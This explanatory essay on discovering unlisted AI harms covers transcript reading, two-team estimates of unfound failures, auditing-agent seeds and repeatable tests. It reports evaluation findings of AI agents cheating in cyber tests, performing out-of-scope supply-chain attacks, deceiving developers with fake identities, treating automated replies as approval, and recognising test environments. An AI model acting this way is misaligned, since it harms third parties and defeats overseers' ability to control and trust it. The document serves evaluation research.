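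Rare harms are easy to lose in this process. If one conversation in 100,000 shows a particular harm, a sample of a million contains about ten examples. A program that divides the million into 1,000 groups, averaging 1,000 conversations each, may put those ten among ordinary questions about physics, for example. A harm that builds up over weeks may not be visible in any single conversation. Only the developer has the full records, which contain its users' private affairs.

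Outsiders can use public material to look for new risks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, analysed 177,000 tools made for AI agents to find out what tasks agents were doing. This kind of analysis can show where to look for risks, such as agents gaining access to bank accounts, but a tool's existence does not show that anyone was harmed through it.

Incident reports start from harms that have occurred. The clearest case of their exposing a gap in a list is the European Commission's first yearly review of the AI Act, where they led officials to notice the missing ban on intimate images.

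The database the Commission used includes both reports of harm and concerns about possible harm. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), records the release of OpenAI's most powerful model. It was included because a news article mentioned the model's ability to hack, which is a reason for concern but not a report of damage. Counting such entries would partly measure how much journalists wrote about a product. Calculating a rate of harm would also require knowing how often people used the system.

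### Reading the transcript as well as the score

Many tests of AI agents produce both a score, such as the share of hacking exercises the agent solved, and a transcript of everything it did. Someone who reads only the score cannot tell whether the agent solved an exercise or found a way round it.

In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cybersecurity evaluations. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the institute defines cheating as any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve the task's goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of tests. If a test checks only the final answer, a successful cheat raises the model's score for skill, even though the behaviour should worry the tester.

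In the summer of 2026, AISI found something more serious in a routine test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents with access to the open internet, and with some of their safety filters off, took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In a later post, AISI examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

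The institute then tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do the same kind of thing. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI prompted Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI used Petri to simulate the whole environment, so the test combined an auditing agent with transcript reading and put no real system at risk. AISI also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

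Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI explicitly told Astra to act only on named parts of the local test environment, it still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

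The transcripts also showed behaviour that the percentages leave out. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer could use these details to change how its agents request and receive approval, but would learn little about what to fix from the 29.2 per cent figure.

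The rates apply to a simulation without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and they do not show how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, since a model may behave differently if it notices signs that its surroundings are not real. In another experiment, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

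OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. OpenAI says in Astra's safety documentation that Astra is better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports OpenAI's claim that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Socket also points out that the launch announcement omitted independent findings of simulated attacks, which OpenAI had described in the longer safety document.

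Both sets of results may be accurate, because the tests used different situations. A model could respect a clearly marked target in one and overstep a vaguer limit in the other. But a customer who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the new model no longer had this problem.

Reading transcripts takes a long time, since a single run can contain hundreds of actions. AISI has published software that helps evaluators choose which parts to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. Evaluators can also ask an AI model to do the first reading, but it may overlook an unfamiliar problem or refuse to help. When the software platform Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack that OpenAI's agents made on it in July 2026, the safeguards of leading American models hindered the work. According to Axios, the company used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, instead.

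### Estimating what remains unfound

A search that finds 58 types of failure does not directly show how many it missed. Two teams can estimate that number by searching separately and checking how much their results overlap. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one team finds 40 types of failure in a model and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The first team therefore found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the failures there are, its 40 must come from a total of 100. In general, if the teams find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> types, with *m* in common, the estimated total is:

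*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> / *m* = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have seen 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 types, so about 42 remain. The estimate is imprecise even if all its assumptions hold. A standard formula for the sampling error puts the total between about 65 and 130, so about 7 to 70 types may remain. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the overlap.

| Types that both teams found | Estimated total | Types seen | Estimated number unseen |
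|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 64 | 136 |
| 12 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 24 | 50 | 46 | 4 |

The method assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a failure the first team found than any other failure. Teams that think alike break this assumption. They look in the same places, find many of the same failures and conclude that few remain undiscovered.

The same error can arise even if the teams never speak to each other, because some failures are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a model has 100 types of failure, and each team has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of the 40 easy ones and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the 60 hard ones. On average, each team finds 38 types, and about 26 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 55. Together the teams have found about 50, so they would estimate that about five remain, when about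 50 do.

Two auditing agents built on the same language model would probably have this problem badly. A better pair might be an auditing agent and a group of people who work with the model every day, or two tools as different as Petri and ANCHOR. Teams that deliberately divide the work cause the opposite error. Their findings will overlap little however thoroughly each team has searched, so the estimate will be too high.

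Someone must also decide when two findings are the same type of failure. If one team reports that a model flatters users' business plans and the other that it praises bad poetry, these could be one type or two. Counting them separately reduces the overlap between the teams' findings and raises the estimate. The total also counts every type equally, so it doesn't show whether the 42 unseen failures are trivial or deadly.

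An AI model's possible harms may have no fixed total, because customers connect the model to new tools, criminals think of new uses, and the developer updates it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contrast AI with medicine, where a regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and has to estimate only how likely it is. For the most advanced AI, they argue, nobody can list all the events whose probabilities one would want to estimate.

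The two-team estimate is most useful for narrow questions, such as how many types of failure similar testers could still find in one version of a coding agent with a given set of tools. When two teams have looked for failures in the same areas, a small overlap between their findings is strong evidence that many remain unfound, but a large overlap may only mean that the teams were alike.

Carpenter and colleagues propose extending the search to harms that have not happened yet. They divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. One group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance specialists would estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive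 caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. A scenario is not evidence that a model would behave as described, but testers could use it as a starting point for an audit.

### Whether auditing agents only find what they are told to look for

Petri 2.0 comes with 181 seed instructions, so critics can fairly say that it has a list of its own. Testers may use far fewer. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a study of how to make Petri's scenarios more lifelike, discarded 32 seeds as unsuitable and drew a random 50 from the other 149 to save money. For its experiments with coding agents, it used the 12 that fitted best and added a reworded version of each in case the results depended on the exact phrasing.

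A seed is much less restrictive than a benchmark question, because the auditor invents the situation and reacts to what the target does, so it may find behaviour that the seed didn't mention. But if no seed leads the auditor to play a lonely teenager or a patient with delusions, it is unlikely to find out how the model treats such people. The chemists who found GenX by non-targeted analysis had a similar limit, because they could find unexpected compounds only in the river they chose to sample.

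AISI's test of Astra was narrower still, because it looked for a kind of attack that models had already carried out. The institute says that information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing models, but that spotting failures no earlier model has shown "remains an urgent and open technical question". Testers can widen the search by taking seeds from users' complaints, unexpected groups of conversations and people outside the company. They can also ask transcript readers to note anything odd as well as the behaviour being tested.

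### Whether a search can have a pass mark

An open-ended search has no natural pass mark, because no agreed number of discoveries makes a model unsafe. Using the count as a score would also penalize thorough searching. A company that looked hard and found 30 problems would score worse than one that barely looked and found three.

A certifier could still check how a company searched. Using Stelling and colleagues' criteria, such as the time, access and expertise that testers get, an outsider could tell a serious effort from a token one. But a company could meet these criteria on paper with a large team that did not want to find anything. A certifier could check for this by giving the team a model that someone else had trained to have a few harmful habits, and counting how many the team found. This would measure the team's skill only on the kinds of habit the examiners had thought of, but it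 would expose a team that was not trying.

### From a finding to a repeatable test

Open-ended findings are often hard to reproduce. An auditor may improvise a different conversation each time, and a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A single alarming transcript therefore shows that a model can do something, but says little about how often. A developer can turn the finding into a test in several steps:

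1. Save the full transcript with the model version, instructions and settings, then run the same situation many times to see whether the behaviour returns.
2. Change one feature at a time to find out what triggers it. AISI did this when it made the limits on Astra's targets more explicit.
3. Define what counts as a failure, so that two people reading the same transcript will usually agree. "Completed a supply-chain attack on a target outside the scope" is easier to apply than "behaved too aggressively".
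4. Write a varied set of situations that contain the trigger, and keep some of them private so that developers cannot train on them.
5. Run other models on the same set, and publish the failure rates with the number of runs and the test conditions.

AISI followed roughly this process between the summer incidents and the September comparison of three models. Within a few months, it had measured the rate of a behaviour that testers first found by accident.

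Making a search easier to repeat usually limits how freely it can explore. The study of Petri's realism switched off the auditor's ability to go back and try another approach, so that each audit would produce a single conversation and be simpler to measure. It also limited the auditor to 30 turns per audit. These choices are sensible for comparing models, but they prevent the audit from finding failures that appear only on the auditor's third attempt or after a hundred messages. A developer that wants both repeatable results and free exploration would have to keep some auditors unrestricted and pass what they find to a separate, fixed test.

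The new test then has the same weaknesses as any other listed item. Developers can train a model to pass it, as OpenAI did when it used a sycophancy score as a reward for GPT-5. A model trained to leave software supply chains alone might also still overstep its limits in some other way.
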